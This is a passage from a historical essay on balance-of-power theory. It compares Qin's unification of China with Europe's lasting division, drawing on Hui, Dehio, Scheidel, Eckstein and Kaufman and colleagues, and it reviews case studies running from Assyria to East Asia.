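Armies of this kind could beat a weak neighbour but seldom hold what they took, and many wars ended with borders close to where they had started. Hui describes the balance between France and the Habsburgs as one of "relative weaknesses". France had earlier started on a different course when Charles VII set up a standing cavalry and raised taxes steeply in 1445, near the end of the Hundred Years' War. But he kept mercenaries in the infantry and went on selling offices, and when his successors wanted Italy, they turned to the methods that produced an army fastest.

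Hui's article passes over Louis XIV, although his reign is among the better evidence for balancing. Levy (1985) points out in *Theories of General War* that England fought on Louis's side in the first of his three major wars, against the Dutch. By the later two, France had become so threatening that nearly all the great powers combined against it, and it had no major ally. Qin's neighbours seldom formed a comparable coalition. French finances alone can't explain Louis's defeats, because the opposing coalition grew in step with the threat.

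Some states did reform. Prussia, overrun in the Thirty Years' War, built up its administration and beat Austria in 1740. Russia did the same and defeated Sweden in 1709. Austria followed with more limited reforms, and the three later divided Poland among themselves, much as Qin and its rivals had divided weaker neighbours.

### Why Napoleon came closest

The French Revolution abolished the expedients that kings had relied on for three centuries. France now had direct rule from the centre, universal conscription, a national tax system and promotion by merit, which is how Napoleon rose. Conscripts cost far less than mercenaries and fought better. Napoleon was also good at isolating his enemies, and several times he had most of Europe on his side against a single opponent. Hui thinks that by 1810 he was on the verge of conquering Europe as Qin had conquered China.

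She gives several reasons why Napoleon failed, and most go back to how late France reformed. Qin could copy from centuries of other states' experiments, while France had to invent nearly everything at once. Qin's reforms also looked familiar, so they caused little alarm for decades, but revolutionary France immediately frightened every monarch in Europe. The countries Napoleon conquered had much weaker administrations than the Chinese states, which made them harder to govern and tax.

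France still needed allies, because the Revolution had inherited the old monarchy's crippling debts. Allies supplied half of the 600,000 men Napoleon gathered against Russia in 1812. Qin reportedly sent 600,000 against Chu in the 220s BC, all from its own population. If that figure is accurate, Qin's effort was far greater for its size, since France had about 25 million people and all the Warring States together had perhaps 20 million. A ruler who depends on foreign troops also can't massacre defeated armies, because he may need them later. Prussia and Austria therefore survived to rebuild their forces and change sides, and disbanded Spanish soldiers became guerrillas.

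Britain could pay them to turn on him because it had developed a system of public credit that let the government borrow directly from its population at large. Hui counts this as a self-strengthening reform because it increased what the state itself could raise, although it grew out of the same loans and mercenary wars that weakened France. But a loan might count as an expedient when the borrower loses and as a reform when it wins. Her distinction holds up only if someone can tell the two kinds of borrowing apart before the war is over, perhaps by checking who collects the taxes that repay the loans.

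### Dehio's powers at the edge

In *The Precarious Balance*, the German historian Ludwig Dehio explained Europe's escape differently. According to Levy's summary, Dehio identified six bids for hegemony, by Charles V, Philip II of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, the Kaiser's Germany and Hitler's. Each led to a war involving nearly all the great powers, and each failed only because an "insular" power outside the main contest intervened: the Ottoman Empire in the early bids, then Britain, and finally the United States. Russia should be counted with them, since Napoleon lost most of his army there and Hitler's army suffered its heaviest losses there. Dehio's account ends in 1945 with America and Russia, which Kirkus Reviews calls the "brawny new contenders".

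These powers could draw on land and trade that the bidder couldn't reach. Federalists.eu's *Ludwig Dehio* contrasts Prussia and later Germany, which had great powers on several sides and needed large armies to survive, with Britain and, to some extent, the United States, which were political islands protected by their navies. An island power can lose every ally on the continent and still finance the next coalition, as Britain did for most of the Napoleonic Wars.

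Dehio and Hui can both be right about the same war, but they disagree about what would have happened under different circumstances. Dehio's account implies that Charles V might have dominated Europe without the Ottomans in his way, while Hui's implies that he still couldn't have paid his troops. Hui's account is more convincing for the sixteenth century, when even victorious rulers couldn't hold on to what they won.

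Dehio's account explains the twentieth century better than Hui's. Germany had conscription, national taxation and professional officials in 1914 and 1939, and it lost both wars to coalitions that included Britain, Russia and the United States. Self-weakening expedients can't explain those defeats. Hui briefly and correctly describes the twentieth century as a period when stronger coercion met stronger balancing, but says little about where the stronger balancing came from.

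China lacked an outside power of this kind. No state beyond Qin's reach was rich enough to keep the others fighting. Qin itself was at the edge of the system. So was Yan, in the far north-east, but it was weak for most of the period. Qi, on the east coast, was the farthest from Qin of the strong states and might have acted as Britain did, but it withdrew into isolation after 284 BC and was the last to fall.

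### Did reform come before victory?

Qin might have won because of its reforms, or it might have acquired an efficient administration because it kept winning. The timing counts against the simplest version of the second explanation. Qin was losing land until 385 BC, carried out its main reforms in 356 and 350, and by Hui's account became stronger than Wei only in 341. The victories that ruined Han, Wei and Chu came half a century later.

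In *War and Bureaucratization in Qin China* (2003), the sociologists Edgar Kiser and Yong Cai attribute the reforms to an unusually long period of severe warfare, which left the Chinese aristocracy too weak to defend its hold on government posts. Rulers could then replace nobles with trained and disciplined officials. Kiser and Cai also note that Qin's bureaucracy was far from complete. Qin's rulers couldn't monitor their officials well, so they relied on harsh punishments and duplicate posts.

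The sociologist Dingxin Zhao thinks that reform made mass warfare possible in the Warring States period, rather than the other way round. In *Spurious Causation in a Historical Process*, Zhao (2004) counted 20 wars of the period with more than 20,000 reported casualties, and found that 15 of them took place between 317 and 256 BC, after the main wave of reform had ended in about 350. On his account, the reforms began in the states that broke away from Jin, because the founders of those states had just overthrown their own duke and knew what powerful nobles could do to a ruler. Wei's reforms then made Wei a threat to its neighbours, which reformed in response, and each round of war and reform drove the next.

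Kiser and Cai, in a reply printed with Dingxin Zhao's comment, objected that casualties are only one measure of war. There was war in about 75 percent of the years from 722 to 222 BC, so nobles had been dying for centuries before the first reforms. They also dated the start of large-scale war to 405 BC and the first reforms in Zhao, Chu, Qin, Qi and Han to between 403 and 355 BC, so only Wei, in 445 BC, reformed before large-scale war began.

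Both sides can be right if frequent small wars led to reform and reform led to larger wars. Kiser and Cai say that war and reform each caused the other. Hui's argument needs only the claim that reform led to conquest, and Dingxin Zhao supplies some of the best evidence for it. Jin conquered 17 states in the seventh century BC. It conquered only three between 592 and 453, after its great families began fighting each other and its ruler lost control of them, although its location had not changed.

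Hui holds that the first Chinese states to bid for dominance, including Chu, built up their administrations from the beginning, while their European counterparts hired soldiers and borrowed money. Dingxin Zhao agrees that Chu was an early reformer, citing its many official titles and a detailed plan for building a city's walls in 598 BC. Kiser and Cai reply that the Egyptians built pyramids without a modern bureaucracy, and that early modern France created more official titles to sell them. Chu's kings also chose their officials from the nobility. If Chu was not a reformed state in the seventh century BC, then early China and early modern Europe started out more alike than Hui thinks.

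The economist Joy Chen has since counted reforms directly, by listing the counties that each state founded (*State Formation and Bureaucratization*, 2024). Counties were a sign of central control because the ruler could dismiss the officials who ran them, whereas a noble who held a fief kept its taxes and commanded its troops. Before 481 BC, Chu and Jin had founded the most counties, and Qin had none on record. Between 394 and 308 BC, Qin founded 23, Wei 14, Han seven, Zhao five and Chu three. Qin founded another 39 between 307 and 222 BC.

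These figures fit the idea that Qin reformed more thoroughly than its rivals, but a state that conquers land also has more places to put counties. Another 123 of Qin's counties, nearly two-thirds of its total, have no date, so nobody can say whether Qin founded them before or after its great victories.

### What two cases can support

With only two systems, the comparison cannot show which of their differences explains the outcomes. Hui rejects three rival explanations, including geography and culture. She argues that China also had mountain ranges and great rivers, and that Europeans shared a civilisation just as the Chinese did.

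Her answer on weapons is weaker. She doubts that swords and bows favoured conquest while artillery favoured defence. But whether a weapon favours conquest or defence depends on the fortifications of its time, and European engineers redesigned their fortresses to withstand cannon.

Her evidence that balancing was weaker in China than in Europe is also incomplete. She counts eight allied responses to 51 wars in China but gives no matching count for Europe, and many of the 51 may have been too small to need an alliance. Some scholars think balancing against Napoleon was feeble too. She replies mainly by pointing to Britain's determination to stop him, which again gives much of the credit to an outside power.

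Dingxin Zhao's 2015 book *The Confucian-Legalist State* challenges the comparison. According to Hui's review, Zhao considers the similarities superficial because Chinese rulers never regarded one another as sovereign equals and saw nothing wrong with annexation. Hui answers that Zhao himself admits Europe's great powers largely ignored each other's sovereignty too. Zhao also denies that Qi was ever Qin's equal, since Qin started many more wars and killed many more enemy soldiers. Hui replies that this measures how aggressive Qin was, not how strong. If Qi was as strong as Qin until 284 BC, the other states had an excuse for not uniting against Qin earlier. Otherwise, they could see the danger and still failed to act.

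According to the same review, Hui attributes the two systems' different beginnings to whether trade expanded before or after the states came into regular conflict. When Europe's great wars began, its kings could use existing financiers and mercenaries, while early Chinese rulers had to build up their own administrations. If she is right, commercial wealth helped keep Europe divided, partly by giving ambitious kings an easier but worse way to pay for war.

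Comparing states that bid for dominance within China avoids some of these difficulties, because they shared a culture, a technology and a period. Wei and Qin are the most useful pair. Wei reformed first and Qin copied its reforms, yet Wei's bid collapsed within about fifteen years and Qin's succeeded, so reform alone was clearly not enough. Dingxin Zhao notes that Wei had potential enemies in every direction and that Han's territory nearly cut it in two. Qin, in the far west, could choose whom to fight and when.

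A state's position may also have affected whether it reformed. Chen argues that a noble who owns a district will fight hard to keep it, so a ruler who expects invasion has reason to grant fiefs. A county official, who can lose his post, has to join distant attacks even when he gains little from them, so counties suit a ruler who plans to conquer. Her data on Jin and Chu before 481 BC fit this argument. Districts on a border were about 27 percent more likely to be fiefs, and after a ruler founded a county, long-range attacks in the surrounding area rose by about a quarter. The less centralised states were mostly in the middle of the system, where the major powers threatened them, and the more centralised ones were near its edges.

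Chen leaves the link between centralisation and Qin's final conquest to later research. But if her argument holds for Qin, a safe position at the edge made both reform and victory easier, and some of the success Hui credits to reform was due to Qin's location.

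## Why Rome unified the Mediterranean and why no later empire reunified Europe

Rome, like Qin, started on the western edge of a richer world. Rosenstein, in *Republican Rome*, estimates that around 500 BC it had perhaps 820 square kilometres of territory and 25,000 to 40,000 people, which made it about the size of the largest Etruscan cities to its north. Scheidel notes that Rome and Qin both spent their early centuries fighting neighbours of their own size, protected by mountains or sea, while the great powers farther east were busy elsewhere. Both had become great powers themselves by the time they had to fight one.

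### Soldiers instead of taxes

Rome's main advantage was the number of men it could send to war. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama 2021), a review of Scheidel's *Escape from Rome*, compares the size of armies with the populations that supported them. Settled farming societies normally kept less than 1 percent of their people under arms, because every soldier ate food that someone else had to grow.

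| State | Date | Population | Army | Share under arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qing China | 1700 | 150 million | 800,000 | 0.5% |
| Roman Empire | AD 100 | 60 million | 360,000 | 0.6% |
| France | 1695 | 20 million | 400,000 | 2% |
| Prussia | 1750 | 3.75 million | 150,000 | 4% |
| Roman Republic | 225 BC | 3 million | 160,000 | 5.3% |
| Sweden | 1707 | 1.4 million | 120,000 | 8.5% |

Sweden couldn't sustain its effort, and its military power collapsed within the century. The Roman Republic kept up rates of 5 to 8 percent for several centuries.

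Some of Rome's manpower came from reforms in the fourth century BC that resemble Qin's in the same period. Rome extended conscription to all its citizens, registered adult men regularly, taxed citizens to pay for war and gave soldiers conquered land. It also abolished debt bondage, which protected the small farmers who filled its armies. But much of the manpower came from people Rome had absorbed. It gave citizenship to immigrants and freed slaves far more readily than other ancient cities did. Most of the Italian communities it defeated became allies, which governed themselves and owed Rome troops, and their leading families shared in the profits of later wars. These allies added a lot to Rome's strength and cost it little, because Rome didn't have to administer them. Koyama compares the system to a criminal gang that compensates its victims by enrolling them in further crimes. Such a system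 has to keep fighting to stay together, and by Scheidel's count Rome was at war in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BC.

*'A Republic for Expansion'* (Deudney 2007) connects Rome's empire with its constitution. The idea of a republic built for expansion comes from Machiavelli, who argued that Rome gained a lasting empire, while Sparta and Venice did not, because it armed its common people and admitted foreigners. Sparta kept foreigners out and Venice kept its commoners out of its wars, so both were calmer at home but had too few men of their own to hold what they won. Rome's policies gave it more men but also caused constant quarrels between nobles and commoners, who could refuse to fight until they got concessions. Waltz's theory leaves this out because it treats states as differing only in strength. If Machiavelli was right, one of two equally strong states can gain far more than the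 other from winning the same war.

Rome is also an awkward case for Hui's theory. It had mass conscription, the most important of her self-strengthening reforms, but hardly any bureaucracy. Its aristocrats governed with the help of friends, slaves and freedmen, and left much of the public finance to private contractors, which Hui would call a self-weakening expedient. Scheidel thinks Rome could manage this way because, after 295 BC and certainly after 202, it seldom fought a state that could mobilise on the same scale. Qin's rivals were much closer to its equals, and only a more intrusive administration could give Qin a decisive lead. Rome's thin administration slowed annexation, which is one reason its hegemony lasted so long before direct rule replaced it. The republic's constitution did not survive this expansion. As the armies became professional, their commanders turned them against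 each other, and the last of these commanders became a monarch.

The kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean had good armies that they couldn't easily replace. The Seleucid kingdom in Syria and the Ptolemaic kingdom in Egypt each relied on a core of about 36,000 heavy infantry and cavalry, with some 15,000 mercenaries. Rome could lose an army of that size and raise another. Carthage was a harder opponent. In its second war with Rome, from 218 to 201 BC, its revenue and manpower equalled and at times exceeded Rome's. Its general Hannibal destroyed several Roman armies in Italy but couldn't persuade enough of Rome's allies to desert.

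Rome took control of the western Mediterranean from Carthage in their first war. It struggled against this single naval rival, and Scheidel suspects that more rivals at sea would have stopped it. No later power has held the whole Mediterranean coast for long.

### The embassies of 201 BC

The Greek east had its own balance of power, and states there brought Rome into it. Macedon, the Seleucid kingdom and Egypt had dominated the region for about eighty years. Then Egypt began to collapse, as rebels took much of the countryside, a five-year-old inherited the throne, and a series of weak governments fell to coups and riots. Philip V of Macedon and Antiochus III, the Seleucid king, agreed to destroy the Egyptian regime and take its possessions.

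*The Diplomacy of Intervention in the Middle Republic* (Eckstein 2009) reconstructs how the weaker states reacted. Rhodes and Pergamum, bitter rivals until then, formed an alliance against Philip. In autumn 201 BC, envoys from Rhodes, Pergamum, Athens and Egypt arrived in Rome to ask for help. Rome sent Philip an ultimatum the next year and went to war when he rejected it.

Rome was in poor condition for another war. The recorded number of adult male citizens had fallen from about 270,000 before Hannibal's invasion to 137,000 in 209, and had recovered only to 219,000 by the end of that war. (Eckstein doubts the exact numbers but accepts the trend.) Celts in northern Italy had just killed a reported 7,000 Roman soldiers. The citizens' assembly was reluctant to authorise the new war, and some of the men sent east mutinied in 199. The Senate still needed Greek geography explained to it in the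 war's third year.

Eckstein thinks the envoys changed the senators' minds by describing what would follow if Rome did nothing. With Egypt's resources, Antiochus might eventually have had three times, and Philip twice, the military strength that Carthage had given Hannibal. The senators could not check this, but they knew that Hannibal had reached Italy from Spain, so they could no longer count on distance to protect them.

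The Greeks, by contrast, saw Philip and Antiochus, who were close, as a greater threat than Rome, which was across the Adriatic. They made this judgement even though a Rhodian envoy had publicly denounced Rome's conduct six years before their embassies to Rome, and Eckstein believes that the four governments knew they might end up under Roman hegemony. According to ahorbinski's reading notes on one of his earlier books, Eckstein calls Rome "the least threatening great power" and the result "empire by invitation". Rome defeated Macedon by 196 BC and Antiochus by 188. Eckstein's *Rome Enters the Greek East* dates unipolarity from about 188, thirteen years after the embassies.

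Many historians reject this version and regard the envoys as a pretext. In their view, Rome kept going to war because its aristocrats needed victories to advance their careers, its poor wanted land and plunder, and its alliance existed to fight. Eckstein accepts most of this but replies that the other states were warlike too, so it can't explain why Rome won. Rhodes and Pergamum, for example, were aggressive whenever they had the means. Scheidel objects that Eckstein exaggerates how harsh the Mediterranean was, since the wars among the Chinese states were more severe.

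Some of Eckstein's reconstruction is guesswork, because the account of the embassies by Polybius, the best ancient historian of the period, is lost. Still, Rome was exhausted, so it was probably not looking for a war in Greece in particular. Its military system allowed it to fight one anyway.

The Greek states acted as balancing theory predicts when they saw a threat, dropped their quarrels and found a strong ally. But by the strict definition in Kaufman and colleagues, they may have been bandwagoning, because they joined the side that came to dominate the whole Mediterranean. That depends on whether Rome was already the strongest power there in 201 BC, which nobody at the time could have known. Rome came from outside the Greek contest and ended the division among the Greek states, whereas in Dehio's account of modern Europe, powers from outside the main contest repeatedly kept the continent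 divided.

### Seven chances for a second Rome

Scheidel thinks Rome's fall needs no special explanation, because every empire that didn't turn into a nation state eventually broke up. He is surprised, however, that no similar empire replaced it. He finds that no later power ruled more than about 20 percent of Europe's people. The maximum share was similarly low in the lands Rome had once held, so the contrast with Rome doesn't depend on choosing Europe as the region to measure.

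To find out whether this was luck, he looks for moments when history might have gone differently. He follows two rules, according to Koyama. The first, the "minimal rewrite," is to change as little of the real history as possible and make no arbitrary changes. The second is not to rely on secondary effects of that change. Europe's division was an accident if a small change would have produced an empire, and robust if only large changes would have done so.

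He tests Rome's own rise in the same way, by looking for small changes that would have prevented it. The best candidate is a western campaign by Alexander the Great in the late fourth century BC, which might have upset the balance in Italy before Rome had won there. He finds very few later possibilities. He considers even Hannibal's invasion "unpromising", since Hannibal lacked the men to besiege Rome and failed three times to take Nola, a much smaller city.

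Scheidel examines seven moments after Rome's fall when an empire might have reunified Europe. The earliest may have been the most promising. In the sixth century, Justinian, who ruled the surviving eastern half of the empire from Constantinople, reconquered North Africa and Italy. Bubonic plague and new invasions then undid much of his work. Even without the plague and invasions, his armies would have been too small to hold western Europe as Rome's had.

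The Arab conquests of the seventh and eighth centuries reached what is now France, where the Frankish leader Charles Martel defeated an Arab army in 732. Reversing that result would be a very small change to history, and it would probably have given the Umayyad caliphate one more distant province that it couldn't control. The caliphs already had trouble controlling their conquests. Their regional armies were largely autonomous and kept local revenue, and the caliphate ruled from the Atlantic to the Indus for only about forty years.

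Charlemagne, the Frankish king who took the title of emperor in 800, depended on nobles who had land and armed men of their own, because Frankish kings had gradually lost the ability to count and tax their subjects. Charlemagne's grandsons divided the empire, but even a single heir would have had no tax system.

The German emperors of the tenth to thirteenth centuries would have needed the largest changes to actual history to reunify Europe. By then, different people controlled money, soldiers and religious authority. According to Koyama, an empire-builder who had won his wars would still have had to create a fiscal system from nothing, destroy the local nobilities, crush the independent cities and bring the Church under control. The popes could also play one ruler off against another.

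The Mongols beat every field army they met in Poland and Hungary in 1241, and withdrew the next year after their Great Khan died. Even if he had lived, central and western Europe would not have had enough pasture for Mongol armies, which needed about ten horses for each man. Koyama adds that a Mongol victory would probably have left the unconquered part of Europe even more divided.

Scheidel's last two junctures are the Habsburg and Ottoman ambitions of the sixteenth century and the French wars from Louis XIV to Napoleon, and he adds the Second World War as a coda. In these cases, other states were the main obstacle. In Stanford News' *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says*, Scheidel contrasts these states with Rome's opponents, which Rome could defeat one by one because the larger kingdoms were busy fighting each other. The opponents of Charles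 V and Napoleon formed alliances. A counterfactual in which Europe is reunified has to remove several enemies at once, because the others could go on fighting after one was beaten.

He concludes that no small, plausible change to history would have produced a second Rome at any of the seven junctures. Medieval rulers were too weak at home to build an empire. Later rulers became strong enough to try, but by then their neighbours had grown stronger too.

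### Objections to the counterfactuals

Some critics, such as Peter Thonemann in a review that Koyama cites, think Scheidel's ban on secondary effects decides the matter in advance. Koyama agrees that the rule is too strict for exploring alternative histories for their own sake. But he thinks Scheidel needs to show only that the chance of a Europe-wide empire was low and falling, and that Scheidel does show this.

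The critics have a stronger case than Koyama allows, because a rule that excludes chains of secondary effects would make nearly every empire look implausible before it happened. Rome's empire grew through such a chain, in which victory in Italy supplied the men to beat Carthage, and victory over Carthage left Rome free to fight in Greece. Someone applying the same rules in 500 BC, when Rome held 820 square kilometres, would have found no minimal rewrite that led to an empire of four million square kilometres.

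The overall chance of a lasting empire was also low only if each of the seven attempts had a very small chance of success. Suppose each had a one in ten chance, independent of the others. The probability that all seven would fail is then 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent, so Europe's division would have been roughly a coin toss. If each had a one in fifty chance, the probability that all would fail rises to 87 percent. Scheidel's method can't distinguish between these cases, because it gives no probabilities. His best defence is that the attempts weren't independent. If Charlemagne and the German emperors failed for the same reason, a lack of taxation, their failures were less of a coincidence.

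Koyama also has a more general reservation about Scheidel's use of counterfactuals. Economists estimate the effect of a policy by comparing many cases with and without it, but there is only one Europe to study. He calls Scheidel's method more of an art than a science, and says that counterfactuals usually work better with an explicit model behind them. Scheidel argues in the book that every causal claim already contains a counterfactual, so historians should state it openly, where others can challenge it. That is a good reason to use the method, but it doesn't make any particular conclusion more reliable.

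### Why China came back together

China is the obvious test of Scheidel's explanations, because the Han dynasty collapsed much as Rome did. Warlords weakened the central government, which ended in 220. In the fourth century, conquerors from the northern frontier took the old heartland, while a Chinese court survived in the south, much as the Roman court did in Constantinople. The two histories diverged only in the sixth century, when the Sui dynasty reunified China and Justinian failed to reunify the Roman Empire.

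| Period of division | Main powers | Who reunified China |
|---|---|---|
| 220–280 | Three kingdoms | Jin, for about three decades |
| c. 311–589 | Frontier conquerors in the north, Chinese dynasties in the south | Sui, followed by Tang |
| 907–979 | Five short dynasties in the north, smaller kingdoms mostly in the south | Song, except for part of the far north |
| 1127–1279 | The Jurchen and then the Mongols in the north, Song in the south | Yuan, the Mongol dynasty |
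| 1351–1382 | Rebel states and the remains of Yuan rule | Ming |
| 1644–1683 | Qing in the north, Ming loyalists and rebel generals in the south | Qing, the Manchu dynasty |

Taxation is the best-supported explanation. Scheidel adapts it from the historian Chris Wickham, who studied what became of Rome's provinces. A ruler who can count and tax his subjects can pay his own army, and local elites then want posts and salaries from him. Without taxes, he has to bargain for soldiers with landowners who have little need of him. Western Europe's kings gradually came to depend on landowners in this way. Paying soldiers with land probably weakened the kings further, because each grant left them with less of it.

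North China had gone far in the same direction. By the fifth century, aristocratic families there lived in fortified manors with their own armed followers, and the Northern Wei dynasty, which had conquered the region, had little control over them. *Leviathan Reborn*, by Chen, Wang and Zhang, traces how the dynasty regained control. In 485 it sent agents into the villages to register the population and began distributing land to commoners under state supervision. The aristocrats stood to lose the most, and the dynasty compensated them with government posts.

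The evidence comes from the careers of about 2,600 members of the elite between the third and seventh centuries. After the reform, more men from districts with private castles entered the bureaucracy, and they got better posts. They were more likely to serve in the national government, and those who rose high in it more often settled their children in the capital and married into the royal family. When they governed a region, it was usually not their own. Rebellions didn't increase in the affected districts.

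Chen and colleagues see this reform as the foundation of the reunification of 589. Their data are good evidence that the bargain with the aristocrats held, but weaker evidence about a conquest that came 104 years after the reform, when the Northern Wei had already broken up in 534. The study does show that much of China's bureaucracy had stopped working and that rulers rebuilt it from a model officials still remembered, contrary to the common idea that it simply survived. Rulers in the former western Roman provinces had much less left to copy.

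Ideology is a weaker explanation than it seems. Confucian scholars taught that the realm should be united, but Christians and Muslims also believed in unity. Charlemagne and the German emperors claimed the title of Roman emperor without gaining Rome's power. Confucianism also had to compete with Buddhism and Daoism during China's long division. Scheidel thinks Confucianism mattered more for the trained administrators it gave rulers than for its ideal of unity, whereas the western Church was an independent organisation with its own interests. But the Byzantine emperors controlled their church, which suggests that the pope was independent partly because western kings were weak.

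The Chinese script made a large state easier to run and to restore, because officials who couldn't understand each other's speech could read the same documents. But a common written language isn't enough to unify a region. Educated people across western Europe shared written Latin for a thousand years while living under separate governments.

Scheidel also mentions luck and position. China escaped the two centuries of recurring plague that struck the early medieval West, and it had no neighbour as strong as the Persians or the Arabs. He treats terrain and distance from the Eurasian steppe as more fundamental than all these causes.

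Scheidel thoroughly tested whether Europe could have been reunified, but Koyama points out that no one has yet written a full counterfactual history of a China that stayed divided. Such a history might need fewer changes to real events than China's reunification suggests. The Song never regained all the northern land that China had lost in the tenth century, so on a strict count China had no single government from 907 until the Mongols finished their conquest in 1279. That is 372 years, longer than the 320 that Hui counts for early modern Europe.

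## Tests of whether states unite against a rising power

China and Rome show that balancing can fail, but the scholars who compared them already knew the outcomes. A broader test is to examine how states in many systems responded when one state became dangerously strong. Kaufman and colleagues tried this with case studies from outside modern Europe. Other researchers counted alliances or looked for systems with exactly three great powers.

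### Eight studies outside Europe

Waltz wrote that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Most of the evidence for this came from modern Europe, which the theory was invented to explain. Kaufman and colleagues argue that European history cannot show that the theory works outside Europe, so they left Europe out of their book. Their eight case studies cover seven systems, because two are about Rome. Hui wrote the chapter on China, so that case is not independent of the theory she had already published.

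Under the strict definition, an alliance or a military build-up counts as balancing only if the states aim to stop a potential hegemon of the whole system, not just a dangerous neighbour.

The case studies examine whether states tried to balance against a rising power as well as whether they prevented hegemony. Hegemony was the outcome in case after case, so a test of outcomes alone would have refuted the theory. Evidence that states tried to balance could still support it, because something outside the theory might have made their efforts fail.

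Defenders of the theory had already added two predictions to explain why some states don't balance against a rising power. Its neighbours should resist more than distant states, since they are its most likely victims and can fight from their own defences. Strong states should resist more than weak ones, whose help would hardly change the result.

### Assyria and its coalitions

Assyria is a good test of these ideas because its neighbours united against it and, for a time, succeeded. According to the historian Gojko Barjamovic, whom Heller quotes, the Near East broke up between about 1050 and 900 BC, and a diminished Assyria survived on the upper Tigris. Its kings then began to campaign westwards, and the nearest Syrian kingdoms paid them tribute.

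The states closest to Assyria gave in, but those farther away united against it, which was balancing by even the strictest definition. In 853 BC, about a dozen rulers led by the king of Damascus fought the Assyrian king Shalmaneser III at Qarqar in western Syria. Israel, often an enemy of Damascus, sent a large force. Shalmaneser claimed victory but advanced no farther, and the coalition held him off again in 849, 848 and 845.

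The coalition depended heavily on the king of Damascus. When he died, a usurper took his throne and the allies left. In 841 BC Damascus faced Assyria alone, while a new king of Israel paid tribute, but the Assyrians failed to take the city.

Assyria then had a civil war, and for decades some of its provincial governors behaved almost like independent rulers. Its rivals had most of a century to prepare. Urartu, a kingdom in the mountains to the north, used the time to draw several Syrian states to its side.

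Tiglath-pileser III, who seized the Assyrian throne in 745 BC, used his victories to gain more lasting control over conquered territory. Earlier kings had mostly collected tribute and gone home, leaving the defeated ruler free to rebel. Tiglath-pileser annexed more of the land, divided large provinces into smaller ones, enrolled conquered soldiers in a standing army and deported whole communities to distant parts of the empire. He defeated Urartu and its Syrian allies in 743 BC.

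About nine years later, Damascus and Israel tried to rebuild the old coalition. According to the Bible, they attacked Judah, which had refused to join, and Judah's king paid the Assyrians to rescue him. He was resisting the threat closest to him, but in the wider system he was bandwagoning, or siding with the rising power. Assyria annexed Damascus in 732 and what remained of Israel about ten years later.

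Several states were still large enough to resist. Elam, in what is now south-western Iran, supported one Babylonian revolt after another, and Egypt encouraged rebels in the west. These states never acted together for long, so Assyria could usually fight them separately. Its army invaded Urartu in 714, recovered Babylonia in 710, defeated an Egyptian force in 701 and captured the Egyptian city of Memphis in 671. It sacked the Elamite capital, Susa, in the 640s.

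In another passage quoted by Heller, Barjamovic calls the result a universal empire that united the Near East from Egypt to Iran. He also describes an internal change from scattered administrative centres to an integrated territory. This change distinguishes Tiglath-pileser's conquests from Shalmaneser's more than any lack of resistance does.

Babylonia shows the limits of Assyria's administration. The Assyrians tried client kings there, then direct rule, then a member of their own royal family, and in 689 they destroyed the city of Babylon. Each arrangement ended in another revolt or a change of policy. In the 620s a rebel named Nabopolassar took the Babylonian throne. In 612 his army and the Medes, a people from western Iran, destroyed the Assyrian capital, Nineveh. By then Egypt was fighting on Assyria's side.

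A supporter of Waltz could count the fall of Nineveh as balancing, but it came 133 years after Tiglath-pileser took power. In the version of the theory that Kaufman and colleagues tested, hegemonies don't form in the first place. The fall of Nineveh also didn't restore an even balance for long. Babylon took over much of the Assyrian empire and then fell to Persia in 539 BC.

### The other systems

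Greek cities successfully resisted Persia even though few of them united against it. When Persia invaded in 480 BC, only about thirty of several hundred cities joined the resistance. Thebes went over to the Persians and Argos stayed neutral. The allies won at sea that year and on land the next. Persia later had more success by paying Greeks to fight each other, and its money helped build the Spartan fleet that defeated Athens in 405.

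In northern India, the kingdom of Magadha gradually absorbed its neighbours and became the core of the Mauryan empire. One of Magadha's main opponents was the Vajjian confederacy, a league of republics. Such a league could give small republics the strength of a larger state, but its members remained independent and could still leave the defence to each other. Buddhist texts say that a minister from Magadha turned the confederacy's members against one another before the army attacked.

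The Aztecs and two allied cities dominated central Mexico, but nearby Tlaxcala held out against them. When the Spaniards arrived in 1519, Tlaxcala fought them briefly and then joined them against the Aztecs. The Greek states had likewise turned to Rome against nearer enemies.

In East Asia, China was much stronger than its neighbours, and they rarely combined against it. Korea and Vietnam acknowledged its superior rank and mostly ran their own affairs. Japan made the main attempt to overturn this order when it invaded Korea in 1592 as a first step towards conquering China. Korea and China drove the Japanese out together, so the region's largest coalition defended the leading power. Vietnam did resist when China tried to rule it directly after 1407, and the Chinese withdrew about twenty years later.

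### What made domination possible

States tried to balance against rising powers in most of these systems, but they often acted late and with too few partners. Weakening one ambitious power could also help another to dominate, as happened when Qi's enemies weakened it in 284 BC, to Qin's benefit.

Kaufman and colleagues argue that lasting domination depends heavily on administrative capacity, a conqueror's ability to turn new land into soldiers and revenue. Without it, an empire has to reconquer the same provinces each time a ruler dies. This largely matches Hui's account of Qin, although Rome managed for a long time with allies instead of officials.

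Expansion of the system, by contrast, helps keep it divided. When an empire reaches new neighbours, its pressure gives them a reason to organise as states, and they can then block its further growth. The Medes may be an example, since Assyria had earlier dealt with many separate Median chiefs, but there is little direct evidence about how they united. Dehio's powers at the edge of Europe are a better-documented case of newcomers preserving a division.

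Shared norms can support either a balance of power or dominance by one state. Europeans came to regard a balance of power as legitimate, while many East Asian governments accepted that China should rank first. People attached to their own local identity also resist foreign rule more stubbornly, as the Babylonians did. It is hard to tell how much norms contributed to China's primacy beyond its material strength, because China was also by far the largest state in East Asia. A better test would be a system whose culture favoured one leader but whose members were about equally strong.

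The eight studies can't establish that hegemony is the normal condition, since most of the systems they cover are famous because someone conquered them. Historians have more evidence of great empires, which left archives and monuments, than of ancient balances of power, which left few inscriptions. The studies also leave out modern Europe, the best example of a system that stayed divided for a long time.

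How the researchers chose their cases matters much less for Waltz's claim, because he meant it to apply everywhere, and a few clear failures are enough to refute a universal rule.

The date a study ends also affects its result. Japan's warlords kept one another in check for about a century after 1467, but two of them then unified the country between 1568 and 1590. A study that ended in 1560 would have counted Japan as a case of successful balancing.

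### Land powers and sea powers

Jack Levy and William Thompson used statistics rather than case studies to test the theory in Europe, where it should hold best. In a 2005 study covering the years since 1495, they compared the sizes of the great powers' armies and examined whether the others allied against the leading land power. Coalitions became likely only when the leader had about a third or more of the great powers' total military strength.

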